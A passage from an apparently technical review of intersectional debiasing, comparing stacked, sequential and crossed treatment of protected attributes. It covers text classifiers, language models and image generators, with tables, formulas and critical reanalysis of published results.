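| INLP, cells | 0.956 | 0.313 | 0.090 | 0.956 | 0.313 | 0.090 |
| INLP, all overlapping groups | 0.917 | 0.242 | 0.090 | 0.904 | 0.224 | 0.088 |
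| Constrained, separate attributes | 0.953 | 0.134 | 0.041 | 0.940 | 0.102 | 0.028 |
| Constrained, cells | 0.949 | 0.225 | 0.065 | 0.908 | 0.110 | 0.028 |
| Constrained, all overlapping groups | 0.951 | 0.170 | 0.049 | 0.905 | 0.137 | 0.035 |

Here the constrained model trained on separate attributes is the best choice. At the 10% trade-off, training on cells matches its average violation but loses three more points of F1. INLP hardly reduces the average violation with any family of groups. Allowing INLP to lose 10% instead of 5% changes nothing for separate attributes or cells, because the fairest model on the development data already lost no more than 5%.

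Subramanian and colleagues conclude that crossing benefits INLP in particular. On this task, crossed groups do better in their plot of fairness against F1 over many settings, but in the table their only advantage is in the maximum violation for all overlapping groups.

### Why crossing helped projection more

According to the researchers, constrained training regulates each group's performance directly, so adding crossed groups brings only mild gains. INLP lacks this direct control. It removes only what its classifiers detect, so if none is trained to detect an interaction, the interaction can stay in the embedding, where the hate speech classifier can use it. Constrained training can adjust the whole model. If most of a crossed group's disadvantage is the sum of a gender effect and a race effect, limits on the marginal groups will remove most of it.

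This account fits the average violations on hate speech better than the maximum ones. At the 10% trade-off, moving from separate attributes to all overlapping groups lowers the maximum violation from 0.242 to 0.199 for INLP, but from 0.274 to 0.150 for constrained training. Limits on the marginal groups evidently miss problems in some cells.

INLP's gain may also come from using more classifiers. With all overlapping groups, it takes the principal component of 80 classifiers instead of four, which could give a steadier estimate even if there were no interactions. Running INLP with 80 arbitrary groups would have tested this.

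### How much could be chance

The tables give one result per method, without error margins, so it helps to estimate what a perfectly fair classifier would score. At 37%, about 1,860 of the roughly 5,000 test tweets would be hateful, or 116 per cell if the cells are equal in size. The cells may be fairly even, since Maheshwari and colleagues count 3,277 of the 14,171 men in the same data, close to a quarter, in one combination of race and age. If the true positive rate were 80% in every group, chance alone would produce an average violation of about 0.02 and a maximum of about 0.08.

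Constrained training's best average of 0.031 is therefore close to what a perfectly fair model would get on this test set. The untreated model's 0.102 is far above that level, so the evidence that debiasing helped is much stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the three families. The difference of 0.010 between INLP on cells and INLP on all overlapping groups could be due to chance. Choosing the settings on a development set of similar size adds noise.

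The occupation results are even less reliable. If half of the 5,400 test biographies belong to nurses, and gender is unrelated to country among them, only about nine describe male nurses from poorer countries. If "nurse" is the positive class, the classification of one of those nine people can change their group's rate by 11 points and the average violation over the eight groups by about 0.014, which is more than the 0.003 difference among INLP's three averages on this task.

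### FaRM: hiding cells without crossing

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, tried to hide attributes from nonlinear classifiers too. Their method, FaRM, uses a formula for the number of bits needed to encode a set of embeddings Z to a precision ε:

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / nε²) ZZᵀ),

where n is the number of embeddings and d is their length. R is large when the embeddings spread out in many directions. R(Z | groups) is the same quantity computed within each group and averaged by group size. When the user has a task in mind, FaRM trains the model to maximise

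−(task loss) + λ × [R(Z | groups) − R(Z)].

The bracket is never above zero. It reaches zero when the matrix ZZᵀ, divided by the number of people, is the same for every group, because sorting people by group then saves no bits. A zero bracket does not guarantee that group membership is hidden. If every woman were at 1 and every man at −1, the matrices would be equal, yet anyone could tell the groups apart. Whether the method hides group membership therefore has to be tested with actual classifiers.

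FaRM has two versions for several attributes, and both are stacked. The *N-partition* version computes a bracket for each attribute and adds the brackets. The *1-partition* version merges the attributes into a single label by placing their indicator columns side by side and dividing by the number of attributes. This does not cross the attributes, because a young woman gets ½ for "young" and ½ for "woman", and there is no column for young women. Putting these values into the formula shows that the 1-partition bracket is the N-partition sum divided by the number of attributes, so the two versions differ only in the strength of the penalty. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi found FaRM's results fairly stable for λ between 0.0001 and 1, so the two versions should perform similarly.

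They tested both on mention detection, using tweets whose authors' age and gender were known. The adversarial baseline trains a second network to predict the attributes and trains the text model to make those predictions fail. Leakage is the number of points by which a nonlinear classifier's F1 score exceeds the score from always guessing the most common group.

| | Task F1 | Leakage of age | Leakage of gender | Leakage of cells |
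|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the task | 88.6 | 14.9 | 16.5 | 20.7 |
| Adversarial baseline | 88.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 9.1 |
| FaRM, N-partition | 87.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| FaRM, 1-partition | 86.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The adversarial baseline nearly hides age and gender individually but still leaks a good deal about their combination. FaRM hides the combination almost completely, though its task score drops by about two points. Its success in hiding the combination is compatible with the algebra of stacking, which leaves an interaction behind only if the embedding contains one. FaRM also retrains the whole model while reducing R(Z), so the embeddings may contain little besides the task label.

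A second leakage measure in the same experiment, *minimum description length*, estimates how many bits a classifier needs to learn the labels, so higher is better. FaRM scores about 468 for cells and the adversarial baseline scores 118.5, but this fourfold difference is hard to trust because the baseline scores 231.5 for age alone. A person's cell includes their age, so learning cells should take at least as many bits as learning age.

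Hiding group membership did not reliably equalise the groups' treatment. The gap in true positive rates between men and women was 0.014 for ordinary BERT, 0.025 for N-partition and 0.009 for 1-partition. All three gaps are small, and the experiment did not measure the gap between cells.

### Later tests

In *Benchmarking Intersectional Biases in NLP*, Lalor, Yang and colleagues (2022) examined ten text tasks with up to five protected attributes. They debiased the embeddings mainly for gender, using INLP for static word embeddings and other methods for BERT and the similar RoBERTa. Accuracy changed little, but crossed groups benefited little. When BERT predicted people's skill with numbers from their writing, the maximum violation was 0.03 for gender, 0.15 for three attributes and 0.30 for all five. After debiasing, the values were 0.03, 0.15 and 0.32. Some of the increase with more attributes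 must come from noise in smaller groups, but noise would not hide a large improvement from debiasing. The study shows that debiasing for gender is not enough, and leaves open whether debiasing for crossed groups would have worked.

The work on levelling down by Maheshwari and colleagues comes closest to a replication. They ran the multi-attribute form of INLP on the same hate speech data and three other datasets, averaging over five runs. They used standard embeddings from BERT or an image model, without fine-tuning them on the task. The figures are for models evaluated on true positive rates.

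| | Balanced accuracy, ordinary training | Balanced accuracy, INLP | Worst-off group, ordinary training | Worst-off group, INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 79% | 67% | 77% | 38% |
| Celebrity photographs | 80% | 80% | 45% | 52% |
| Skill with numbers | 68% | 68% | 61% | 66% |
| Anxiety | 63% | 63% | 47% | 51% |

On hate speech, INLP halved the worst-off group's rate. In a parallel comparison, it improved that group's false positive rate from 47% to 38%. Both changes would follow if INLP made the classifier label fewer tweets as hateful. The method's 2021 success was therefore not repeated on the same tweets with different embeddings. On the other three datasets, INLP helped the worst-off group slightly without reducing accuracy. Maheshwari and colleagues did not compare separate with crossed groups.

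They also found that debiasing helps less as the number of attributes grows. On the celebrity photographs, the best method's improvement over ordinary training for the worst-off group fell from 0.26 with one attribute to 0.03 with four.

### Current language models

There is very little evidence on newer models. In 2023, Gohar and Cheng found relatively few studies of debiasing language models for combinations of attributes, and no published study seems to have repeated the 2021 comparison on a recent large language model.

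In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, the closest recent work, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to screen job applicants and told them to avoid bias. When the prompts included realistic details about the company, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks then computed the difference in the models' mean internal activations for race and for gender, scaled each by how much the activations vary, and moved every applicant's activations to the midpoint between the groups along each direction. This usually reduced the gaps to below 1 point, and always to below 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral-24B, and by 1% to 3.7% for versions of Gemma-3.

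This is a strong result for separate attributes, and Karvonen and Marks obtained it with directions from a synthetic dataset that they did not use for the résumé tests. But using one direction per attribute does not target interactions between attributes, and they report their main results for race and gender separately.

Research on erasure has focused on single attributes. *MANCE* (2026) defines the task as removing one attribute while preserving everything else, and the main result of *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) is the removal of gender from BERT's embeddings. *HInter* (2025) tests large language models for intersectional bias that single-attribute tests miss, but does not compare ways of removing it. Karvonen and Marks's résumés would be a convenient starting point for that comparison because the candidates' names signal both race and gender. An experiment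 could compare interview rates for all four combinations of race and gender, with and without a third direction for the interaction.

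## A comparison in image generation

An image generator asked for a photo of a chief executive may show a white man nearly every time, although the request mentions neither race nor gender. Because the generator determines who appears in its pictures rather than making decisions about people, debiasing usually aims to make the groups appear equally often. In October 2025, Fu and colleagues tried to do this with fair PCA and compared stacked, sequential and crossed versions on the same generator.

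### How FairImagen works

Their system, FairImagen, changes the embedding of a prompt before the generator uses it.

1. The researchers write a small set of prompts that mention a group, such as "a lady playing computer", and label each one with its gender and race.
2. The text encoder of CLIP turns each prompt into a list of embeddings, one per word or part of a word. Their average represents the whole prompt.
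3. Fair PCA uses the labelled prompts to find a projection that keeps as much variation as possible while shrinking the differences between groups.
4. When a user enters a new prompt, such as "a photo of a CEO", the system applies this projection to all its embeddings.
5. It then adds some random noise to the whole-prompt embedding, along a direction that separates one group from the rest.
6. Stable Diffusion 3, the image generator, makes a picture from the result.

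The projection P in step 3 maximises

tr(PᵀΣP) − λ‖BP‖²,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the prompt embeddings and B has one row for each group. The first term is the variation kept, and the second is a penalty for group differences that survive. Because λ is finite, the projection can keep part of a group difference if removing it would cost too much variation. The rows of B are marginal groups in the stacked version and cells in the crossed version. The paper's example has six cells, from two genders and three races (white, Asian and Black).

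The noise in step 5 matters because a neutral embedding does not determine who appears in the image, so the generator may keep producing the same kind of person. Without noise, the faces can also look too neutral. In one example, the system produced a bearded firefighter with noise and a clean-shaven one without it.

The system computes the noise for a group from ν, the group's mean embedding minus the overall mean. It picks one of the group's training prompts at random, takes the dot product δ of that prompt's embedding with ν, and adds ε × δ × ν to the new prompt. The user chooses ε, the strength of the noise.

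### Scoring the images

Fu and colleagues generate 12 images per prompt and use DeepFace, a face classifier, to label the gender and race of the people in them. If there are k groups and group i makes up a share pᵢ of the people, then

fairness = 1 − Σ|pᵢ − 1/k| / [2(1 − 1/k)].

The score is 1 if all groups are equally common and 0 if only one group appears. For gender, it equals twice the share of the less common gender, so 3 women among 12 people give a score of 0.5.

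A fair generator that chose each person's gender by tossing a coin would score about 0.77 on average, not 1, because most batches of 12 would not split exactly in half. For race, the researchers count five groups: Asian, Black, Latino or Hispanic, Middle Eastern, and white. If the training prompts cover only the three races in the paper's example, a perfect split among those three scores 0.5.

Two other measures cover fidelity. CLIPScore, which the paper calls "accuracy", measures how well an image matches its prompt. It is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the two, multiplied by 2.5. MUSIQ, a model trained on people's ratings of pictures, predicts how good an image looks.

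CLIPScore may be biased towards stereotypes. *LightFair* (2025) reports that CLIP's text embedding for "CEO" is closer to the average image of a male CEO than to that of a female CEO. A method that produces more female CEOs could therefore score lower on prompt match even if every picture fits the request.

### Results for the three versions

The FairImagen paper reports the comparison in an appendix. For "hand-written prompts" in the table, the researchers added group descriptions to the prompts by hand and used each description equally often. The last column was calculated for this report.

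| | Gender fairness | Race fairness | Prompt match | Image quality | Published average | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.076 | 0.136 | 0.819 | 0.616 | 0.504 | 0.412 |
| Hand-written prompts | 0.652 | 0.482 | 0.778 | 0.600 | 0.676 | 0.628 |
| Stacked | 0.227 | 0.345 | 0.799 | 0.569 | 0.532 | 0.485 |
| Sequential | 0.106 | 0.345 | 0.771 | 0.525 | 0.467 | 0.437 |
| Crossed | 0.429 | 0.325 | 0.792 | 0.601 | 0.596 | 0.537 |

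Using joint groups nearly doubles gender fairness compared with stacking and improves image quality, but does slightly worse on race fairness and prompt match. Sequential treatment matches stacking on race fairness but is worse on the other measures.

The published average leaves out race fairness, although the experiment was meant to debias both attributes. Including race fairness doesn't change the order of the three versions, but it moves sequential treatment from below the untreated model to above it, because that treatment mainly helps with race.

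The crossed row is also inconsistent. In every other row, the published average is the mean of gender fairness, prompt match and image quality, apart from rounding. In the crossed row that mean would be 0.607, not 0.596, so at least one of the four numbers is probably wrong. If the error is in image quality, the correct figure would be about 0.567, slightly below the figure for stacking, and crossing would no longer have an advantage in image quality. Fu and colleagues report the same image quality for FairImagen in a separate test on gender alone, which suggests the error is there, but it could equally be in the average.

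### A small set of prompts

The untreated model scores 0.076 on gender here and 0.163 in the paper's main experiment, so the two tests probably used different prompts. The paper does not say which prompts the comparison used, but the scores contain a clue. Most of the gender scores are multiples of 1/66, which is what 11 prompts with 12 images each would produce. (The crossed score doesn't fit exactly, perhaps because the classifier missed a face or found two in one image.)

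If this inference is right, the whole comparison is based on 132 images per method. The less common gender for each prompt appeared in 5 of those images without treatment, 7 with sequential treatment, 15 with stacking and about 28 with crossing.

The paper gives no margins of error for the comparison, but another of its results allows a rough estimate. When the researchers repeated their gender experiment with ten random seeds, FairImagen's fairness score had a standard deviation of about 0.024. If this experiment used the main test set of 100 prompts, the standard deviation for 11 prompts would be about three times as large, or 0.07. The difference between two such scores would have a standard error of about 0.10. Crossing's gain of 0.20 on gender is twice that, so it is probably real, but the true gain could be much smaller or larger. The difference of 0.02 on race could easily be chance.

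### The main experiment

The main experiment compares the crossed version of FairImagen with other methods on 100 professions. The table shows selected results for debiasing gender and race together.

| | Gender fairness | Race fairness | Prompt match | Image quality | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.163 | 0.193 | 0.785 | 0.574 | 0.429 |
| Hand-written prompts | 0.690 | 0.478 | 0.747 | 0.574 | 0.622 |
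| Instruction to avoid bias | 0.287 | 0.304 | 0.764 | 0.591 | 0.487 |
| TBIE | 0.400 | 0.286 | 0.776 | 0.546 | 0.502 |
| FairQueue | 0.057 | 0.340 | 0.773 | 0.606 | 0.444 |
| FairImagen | 0.537 | 0.320 | 0.753 | 0.544 | 0.539 |

TBIE removes the main directions along which words for different groups vary. FairQueue starts each picture from a prompt that mentions no group, then strengthens the chosen group's features in later steps. FairImagen has the best average score of the automatic methods, whether or not the average includes race fairness. Fu and colleagues write that FairImagen also beats the other automatic methods on fairness in every setting, but FairQueue scores higher on race here (0.340 against 0.320). FairImagen's gains come with some loss of prompt match and image quality compared with the untreated model.

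Hand-written prompts are much fairer than FairImagen on both attributes, with similar prompt match and better image quality. The researchers treat them as an upper bound because writing a suitable prompt for every image is laborious. That objection is weak when the attributes are known in advance, since a program could add "Asian woman" or "Black man" to each prompt at random. Hand-written prompts are also not always the upper bound, since FairImagen scored higher for fairness in a separate test on age (0.412, compared with 0.210).

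A better argument for FairImagen is how it handles prompts that already imply a gender. For the prompt "a middle ages blacksmith", the hand-written method produced some women, while FairImagen produced mostly men. Whether that is an advantage depends on what the user wants, but a method that ignores context will sometimes produce historically inaccurate pictures.

### Why crossing may have done better

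Fu and colleagues credit crossing with avoiding "over-pruning", the loss of useful content along with bias. With exact projections, this can't be the reason, because crossing removes at least as many directions as stacking (here up to five, against three). The researchers retained between 200 and 2,000 dimensions in the embeddings they tested, so a difference of two dimensions would hardly matter anyway.

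#### The penalty

FairImagen's penalty is soft, so the number of groups can affect its strength. The paper describes each row of B as reflecting a group's mean embedding, but its formula adds up the embeddings of everyone in the group without dividing by their number, and this discrepancy is important.

Suppose the training prompts are spread evenly over the six cells, and gender and race have separate, additive effects. If the rows are means, crossing triples the weight of gender in the penalty, because the gender difference appears in six rows instead of two. It doubles the weight of race, which already had three rows.

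If the rows are sums, crossing has the opposite effect. Each cell has a third as many prompts as a gender, so each row's squared gender difference is a ninth as large. There are three times as many rows, so the total weight of gender falls to a third of what it was. By the same reasoning, the weight of race falls to half.

Neither reading explains all the results. With means, crossing would remove more of the gender difference, which fits the higher gender score but not the claim that it preserves more content. With sums, it would preserve more content but leave more of the gender difference in place.

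#### The noise

The noise is a more promising explanation, because gender fairness depends heavily on it. Fu and colleagues compared seven kinds of noise in FairImagen while debiasing for gender. The scores ranged from 0.167 for undirected random noise to 0.455 for the kind described above, a wider range than the gap between stacking and crossing. When they varied the strength of the noise for pictures of firefighters, large negative values gave mostly men and large positive values gave mostly women, so the noise works much like a control for gender.

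Crossing attributes can make this noise stronger even if ε stays the same. Suppose the shifts for women and for Black people each have length 1 and are at right angles to each other and to the overall mean.

- For women, ν has length 1 and δ averages 1, so the noise moves the embedding by an average of ε in the gender direction.
- For Black women, ν is the sum of the two shifts and has a squared length of 2, so δ averages 2. The noise then moves the embedding by an average of 2ε in the gender direction and 2ε in the race direction.

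If the stacked version takes its noise from the marginal groups, which the paper doesn't specify, the same setting would therefore push gender twice as hard in the crossed version. This would explain the higher gender fairness and slightly lower prompt match, since the researchers found that stronger noise generally raises fairness but somewhat reduces fidelity. It would not explain the better image quality, unless that figure is the misprint. Race should also have shown a gain, but it did not.

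#### Tuning

Tuning may explain the lack of a gain on race. The researchers chose each method's settings to get the highest average on 20 development prompts. If that average also left out race fairness, tuning would have favored settings that improved gender balance, regardless of their effect on race. The main experiment fits this explanation. When FairImagen treats both attributes instead of one, its gender score falls only from 0.560 to 0.537, but its race score falls from 0.389 to 0.320.

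Exact sequential projection gives the same result as stacking if it re-estimates the directions, so the poor result for sequential treatment needs a separate explanation. Shortening the embedding twice could explain the loss of image quality. Sequential treatment also had almost no effect on gender, which could mean that only the noise for race, perhaps the last attribute treated, reached the generator.

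All of this remains conjecture. Running the three versions without noise, or with noise of equal strength along the gender direction in each, could test this. Until then, the comparison is evidence that the crossed version of FairImagen balanced gender better than the stacked version, but much weaker evidence that crossing the groups was the reason.

### Balanced attributes, missing cells

A more basic limitation of the comparison is that the paper scores gender and race separately, even though crossing is meant to equalise the cells. Suppose a generator produces these 12 people.

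| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Men | 0 | 2 | 4 |

There are six women and six men, and four people of each race, so gender and race are each balanced, but there are no Black women and no white men. The same fairness formula gives 0.6 when applied to the six combinations of gender and race. It would give 1 if there were two people in each combination.

Stacking could produce such a pattern without it showing in the published scores. Any benefit of crossing for the cells would not show in them either. The experiment may therefore be unfair to crossing, since it omits the measure on which theory most clearly favours crossing. DeepFace labels both the gender and the race of each face, so calculating a score over cells would require no new images.

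### Fairness over cells in other generators

*LightFair* does report a score over cells. It fine-tunes the text encoder so that the embedding of a prompt such as "a doctor" is equally far from the average images of each group. The researchers trained one small add-on module for gender and another for race, loaded both at once, and scored the results over the six combinations of two genders and the same three races.

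| | Bias over cells, untreated | Bias over cells, treated | Prompt match, untreated | Prompt match, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 29.3 | 31.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 29.9 | 30.3 |

The bias measure reflects how unequally often the cells appear, so lower is better. Two modules trained without any cells halved the bias between cells in one generator and reduced it by over a quarter in the other. Prompt match also improved. This shows that separate treatment can substantially reduce bias between cells, as expected if much of the imbalance comes from separate effects of gender and race. The remaining bias might be an interaction, or the modules might not have fully removed the bias on each attribute. A version of *LightFair* trained on the six cells would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not include one.

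In *FairGen*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) also combine separately trained parts. They train a small adapter for each group and choose one at random for each image. They report better results than earlier methods for gender, race and the two combined. They warn that the adapters for one attribute must not interfere with those for another. Such interference would resemble the order effects in sequential debiasing.

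More recent papers are starting to report combined scores. *KG-FairDiff* (2026), which uses a knowledge graph to rewrite prompts, reports results for race and gender both separately and together. *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark covering eight image generators, finds that gender bias has decreased in recent models while racial and intersectional biases persist. It also finds that three debiasing methods had limited effect on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

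#### Rewards for each attribute

*HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes an image generator by reinforcement learning and scores gender, age and race separately. For each attribute, an image receives a reward if it shows a group that is rare in its batch and a penalty if it shows a common one. The total reward is a weighted sum of the three scores.

This is similar to stacking, and it can also miss an absent combination of attributes. In the example with 12 people, both genders are equally common and so are the three races. If the method counted only those three races, every image would receive a reward of zero for gender and race, and training would not push the model to generate the missing Black women.

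The paper's fairness index combines a separate diversity score for each attribute, so it also can't measure what happened to the joint groups. Treating more attributes clearly improved the score. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.521 before training, between 0.581 and 0.630 after training with a reward for one attribute, and 0.677 after training with all three.

#### Choosing a target for each attribute

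*EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) picks a random target for each image, such as "female", and steers the generator towards it without relying on a neutral embedding. In the layers that link the text to the picture, it removes the directions for all values of the attribute and then adds the direction for the target. It does not steer the image if the prompt already specifies the attribute.

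The method treats several attributes by repeating this procedure for each one in turn, at every layer and step. The table gives the average gap between the groups' actual shares and equal shares, so lower is better. Without treatment, these gaps were between 0.17 and 0.47.

| | SDXL, treated alone | SDXL, all four treated | SANA, treated alone | SANA, all four treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.075 | 0.012 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
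| Race | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.111 |
| Age | 0.115 | 0.158 | 0.060 | 0.032 |
| Body type | 0.220 | 0.162 | 0.231 | 0.178 |

Sequential treatment works far better here than in FairImagen. Treating all four attributes together improved the balance of gender and body type in both generators, but the balance of race and age got worse in some cases.

Random targets can also balance cells without forming them. If the method draws each target independently and the images match all of them, every combination is equally likely. With two genders, five races, three ages and three body types, each of the 90 cells would make up about 1.1% of the images.

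However, the generator might follow some combinations less reliably than others. Suppose it turned half of the intended Black women into Black men and made no other mistakes. Black women should be 10% of all images, so the share of women would fall from 50% to 45%. That gap of 0.05 is larger than the gender gaps of 0.012 and 0.009 in the table, so it probably would have shown up. But if the generator also turned half of the intended white men into white women, the two errors would cancel and gender would look balanced. Gaintseva and colleagues report only the gap for each attribute separately, so their results can't rule this out.

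Measuring the cells directly is also difficult, because a classifier has to get every attribute right to put a person in the correct cell. Chen and colleagues tested a widely used face classifier, FairFace, on 518 generated images. It identified gender correctly in 92% of the images, age in 93% and race in 91%, but all three in only 78%. Their own classifier got all three right in 90%.

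## Methods that change training or outputs

Most of the methods described so far change embeddings. Developers can instead change the training data, the training objective or the model's outputs, as constrained training does for text classifiers. The interaction between attributes doesn't depend on embeddings, so it could cause problems for these methods too. A more basic concern is that treating one attribute may harm fairness on another.

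### Side effects on the untreated attribute

Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, tested 11 methods on five datasets about income, reoffending, loan default and health care use. Each dataset has two protected attributes, such as sex and race, with two values each. The researchers treated one attribute and measured the effect on the other, then treated both at the same time and measured the worst-case gap between the four joint groups. They used four kinds of model and three fairness measures, and ran every experiment 20 times.

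Treating one attribute reduced fairness for the other in 57.5% of cases on average, not far above the 50% expected if the treatment changed fairness for the other attribute at random. More worryingly, the harm was both large and statistically significant in 29.1% of cases. Three methods account for most of these cases.

| | Untreated attribute got worse | Much worse | Gap between cells shrank | Shrank a lot |
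|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds processing | 22.5% | 3.3% | 85.0% | 51.7% |
| MAAT | 29.2% | 4.2% | 98.3% | 71.7% |
| Reweighting | 49.2% | 2.5% | 90.0% | 68.3% |
| META | 81.7% | 69.2% | 28.3% | 16.7% |
| Reject option | 85.0% | 68.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Fair-SMOTE | 88.3% | 63.3% | 56.7% | 38.3% |

(The first two columns are for treating one attribute, and the last two for treating both.)

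The reject option method is an example of how the harm arises. It decides uncertain cases in favour of the disadvantaged group. Chen and colleagues point out that these cases tend to be people who are advantaged on one attribute and disadvantaged on the other.

| Approved | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 80% | 80% |
| White women | 50% | 80% |
| Non-white men | 50% | 20% |
| Non-white women | 20% | 20% |

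The approval rates for men and women were 65% and 35%, and both are now 50%. But the gap between white and non-white applicants has doubled from 30 to 60 percentage points. The treatment has changed which applicants have the lowest approval rate without reducing the largest gap between joint groups, which is still 60 points.

Fair-SMOTE creates artificial training examples to balance the data for one attribute, which can unbalance it for another. META optimises a fairness measure for one attribute during training, which can conflict with fairness for another.

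#### When treating one attribute helps another

In most cases, equalised odds processing, which changes some of a model's decisions after training, did not reduce fairness for the untreated attribute. Chen and colleagues suspected that such results depend on how the attributes are related. If the same people were advantaged on both attributes, treating one would also treat the other. They found that fairness for the untreated attribute fell less often in datasets where the two kinds of advantage go together (a rank correlation of −0.64).

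This is weak evidence because the ten data points come from only five datasets, and the attributes in each are almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.10. Two very similar health care datasets have nearly the same correlation, yet treating one attribute reduced fairness for the other in about 69% of cases in the first dataset and 50% in the second.

#### Results for the cells

The methods that most harmed untreated attributes also tended to do badly on the joint groups when applied to both attributes. Some of the side effects may therefore come from poor methods rather than an unavoidable conflict between attributes.

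MAAT reduced the gap between cells most reliably, though it doesn't treat the cells as groups. It trains one model for accuracy and a separate fairness model for each attribute, then combines them. In *LightFair*, separate modules for gender and race also reduced bias between cells. But MAAT lowered the worst-case gap in selection rates by only 29% on average. The study does not compare separate and crossed groups within a single method, so it can't show whether crossing would have reduced the gap more.

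Chen and colleagues did not treat the attributes one after the other, because they expected the second pass to undo the first. For instance, reweighting the training examples to balance race would disturb the weights that balanced sex. They argue this but do not measure it. Repeating the passes could solve the problem for reweighting, much as survey statisticians adjust weights to match one population total after another, but this would balance only the marginal groups.

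#### The cost of a second attribute

Accuracy fell by an average of 2.1% when the methods treated one attribute and 2.4% when they treated two. The F1 score fell by 0.8% and 1.7%, respectively. Chen and colleagues sensibly conclude that studies should not report accuracy alone. However, most of the increase in F1 loss comes from one method, prejudice remover, whose loss rose from 3.4% to 10.4%. Without it, the average F1 losses would be about 0.6% and 0.9%.

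The 11 methods do less well when compared with a crude baseline that replaces more and more of a model's predictions with the most common answer. This equalises the groups but makes the model useless. When treating two attributes, the methods offered a better trade-off between performance and fairness than the baseline in only 52.4% of cases on average. In 18.4% of cases, they made both performance and fairness between cells worse.

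### Side effects in language models

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, looked for side effects of debiasing in ten language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They applied four techniques to each model, targeting gender, race, religion and profession bias one at a time. They measured all four kinds of bias after each of the 160 experiments, for a total of 640 measurements.

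Two of the four techniques project a bias direction out of the model's internal activations, one at a single layer and the other at the last five layers. BiasEdit changes some of the model's weights, and the fourth adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

The test, StereoSet, gives a model a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and three possible continuations: a stereotype, its opposite and an irrelevant sentence. The *stereotype score* S is the percentage of items on which the model prefers the stereotype to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The *language score* L is the percentage on which it prefers a relevant continuation to the irrelevant one. The main measure combines them:

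combined score = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50.

A model with L = 90 and S = 60 has a combined score of 72. If treatment lowers S to 55 and L to 75, the combined score falls to 67.5, although the model is less biased. A lower combined score can therefore mean more bias, less coherence or both.

Debiasing significantly improved the combined score for the targeted bias in 20.6% of the experiments, but significantly worsened the score in 31.5% of the measurements of untargeted biases. Chand and colleagues take this as evidence that reducing one bias often increases others.

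A simpler explanation for at least part of the harm may be general damage to the models, since the targeted scores also fell. On average, targeting race lowered the combined score by 1.70 points for race and 3.20 points for profession, and targeting profession lowered the score for profession by 3.16 points. If treatment exchanged one bias for another, the targeted score should improve while the others get worse. Coherence also fell in seven of the ten models, and smaller models usually lost more.

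Most of the techniques also often failed to reduce the bias they targeted. BiasEdit lowered the stereotype score in 72.5% of its experiments, but the other three did so in only 35% to 45% of theirs. The study therefore supports testing for every kind of bias after an intervention, but it is weak evidence about the side effects of a technique that works.

Some side effects were beneficial. The three largest reductions in an untargeted stereotype score all came from BiasEdit. The language score rose in two of these cases and fell by more than 20% in the third. Religion had both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations, but the test has only 78 items on religion, so a single answer changes the stereotype score by 1.3 points.

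Chand and colleagues suggest treating biases in sequence, ordered by how independent each is of the others, but they did not try this. Their test has no items that measure combinations of attributes, so it can't show what happened to, say, stereotypes about Black women.

### Side effects in image generators

Debiasing an image generator on one attribute can worsen its bias on others. *BiasConnect* (Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025) used an existing method, ITI-GEN, to diversify the people in images of 26 occupations. It treated eight characteristics one at a time, including gender, age, ethnicity, clothing and emotion. Bias on other characteristics got worse in more than 29.4% of cases.

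The BiasConnect tool predicts such effects before treatment. For example, it estimates in four steps how diversifying ethnicity would affect gender in pictures of athletes.

1. Generate 48 images from the plain prompt and 48 from each version that names an ethnicity.
2. Have a model that answers questions about images label the gender of each person.
3. Use a chi-square test to check whether the gender mix differs between ethnicities.
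4. Pool the images from all the ethnicity prompts in equal numbers, as if treatment had succeeded, and check whether the gender mix is now closer to equal shares than it was with the plain prompt.

The score for the last step is

distance from equal shares before − distance from equal shares after,

so a positive score means that treating ethnicity would help with gender. Suppose 60% of the athletes are men with the plain prompt and 80% are men in the pooled images. The distances are 0.10 and 0.30, and the score is −0.20.

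Shukla and colleagues found almost exactly this score (−0.198) for athletes in Stable Diffusion 3.5. The score was negative because the generator showed South Asian athletes mostly as men, so diversifying ethnicity alone would have made the pictures more male. For librarians, varying the clothes had the helpful side effect of varying the emotions (+0.115), because formally dressed librarians looked serious and informally dressed ones looked happy. For salespeople, naming different ethnicities diversified clothing more than naming different clothes did.

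The predictions matched the actual effects of ITI-GEN fairly well, with an overall correlation of 0.70. The correlation ranged from 0.40 for pharmacists to nearly 1 for nurses, although the nurse figure rests on only five pairs of characteristics. The scores were also sensitive to labelling mistakes, shifting by 10% when 5% of the labels were changed at random.

Like the separate fairness scores for FairImagen, this score can fail to detect missing combinations of attributes. If the generator showed only men for half of the ethnicities and only women for the rest, the pooled images would look perfectly balanced. The table behind the chi-square test would reveal the problem because it counts the people in every combination, so users should check it as well as the score.

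BiasConnect offered no way to choose a treatment for several biases at once. *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (May 2025) combines BiasConnect with a mitigation method called InterMit. The paper presents InterMit as the first mitigation strategy to account for intersectional effects, but this claim is too strong because in 2024 *FairGen* had already reported results for gender and race combined.

### A penalty on the joint distribution

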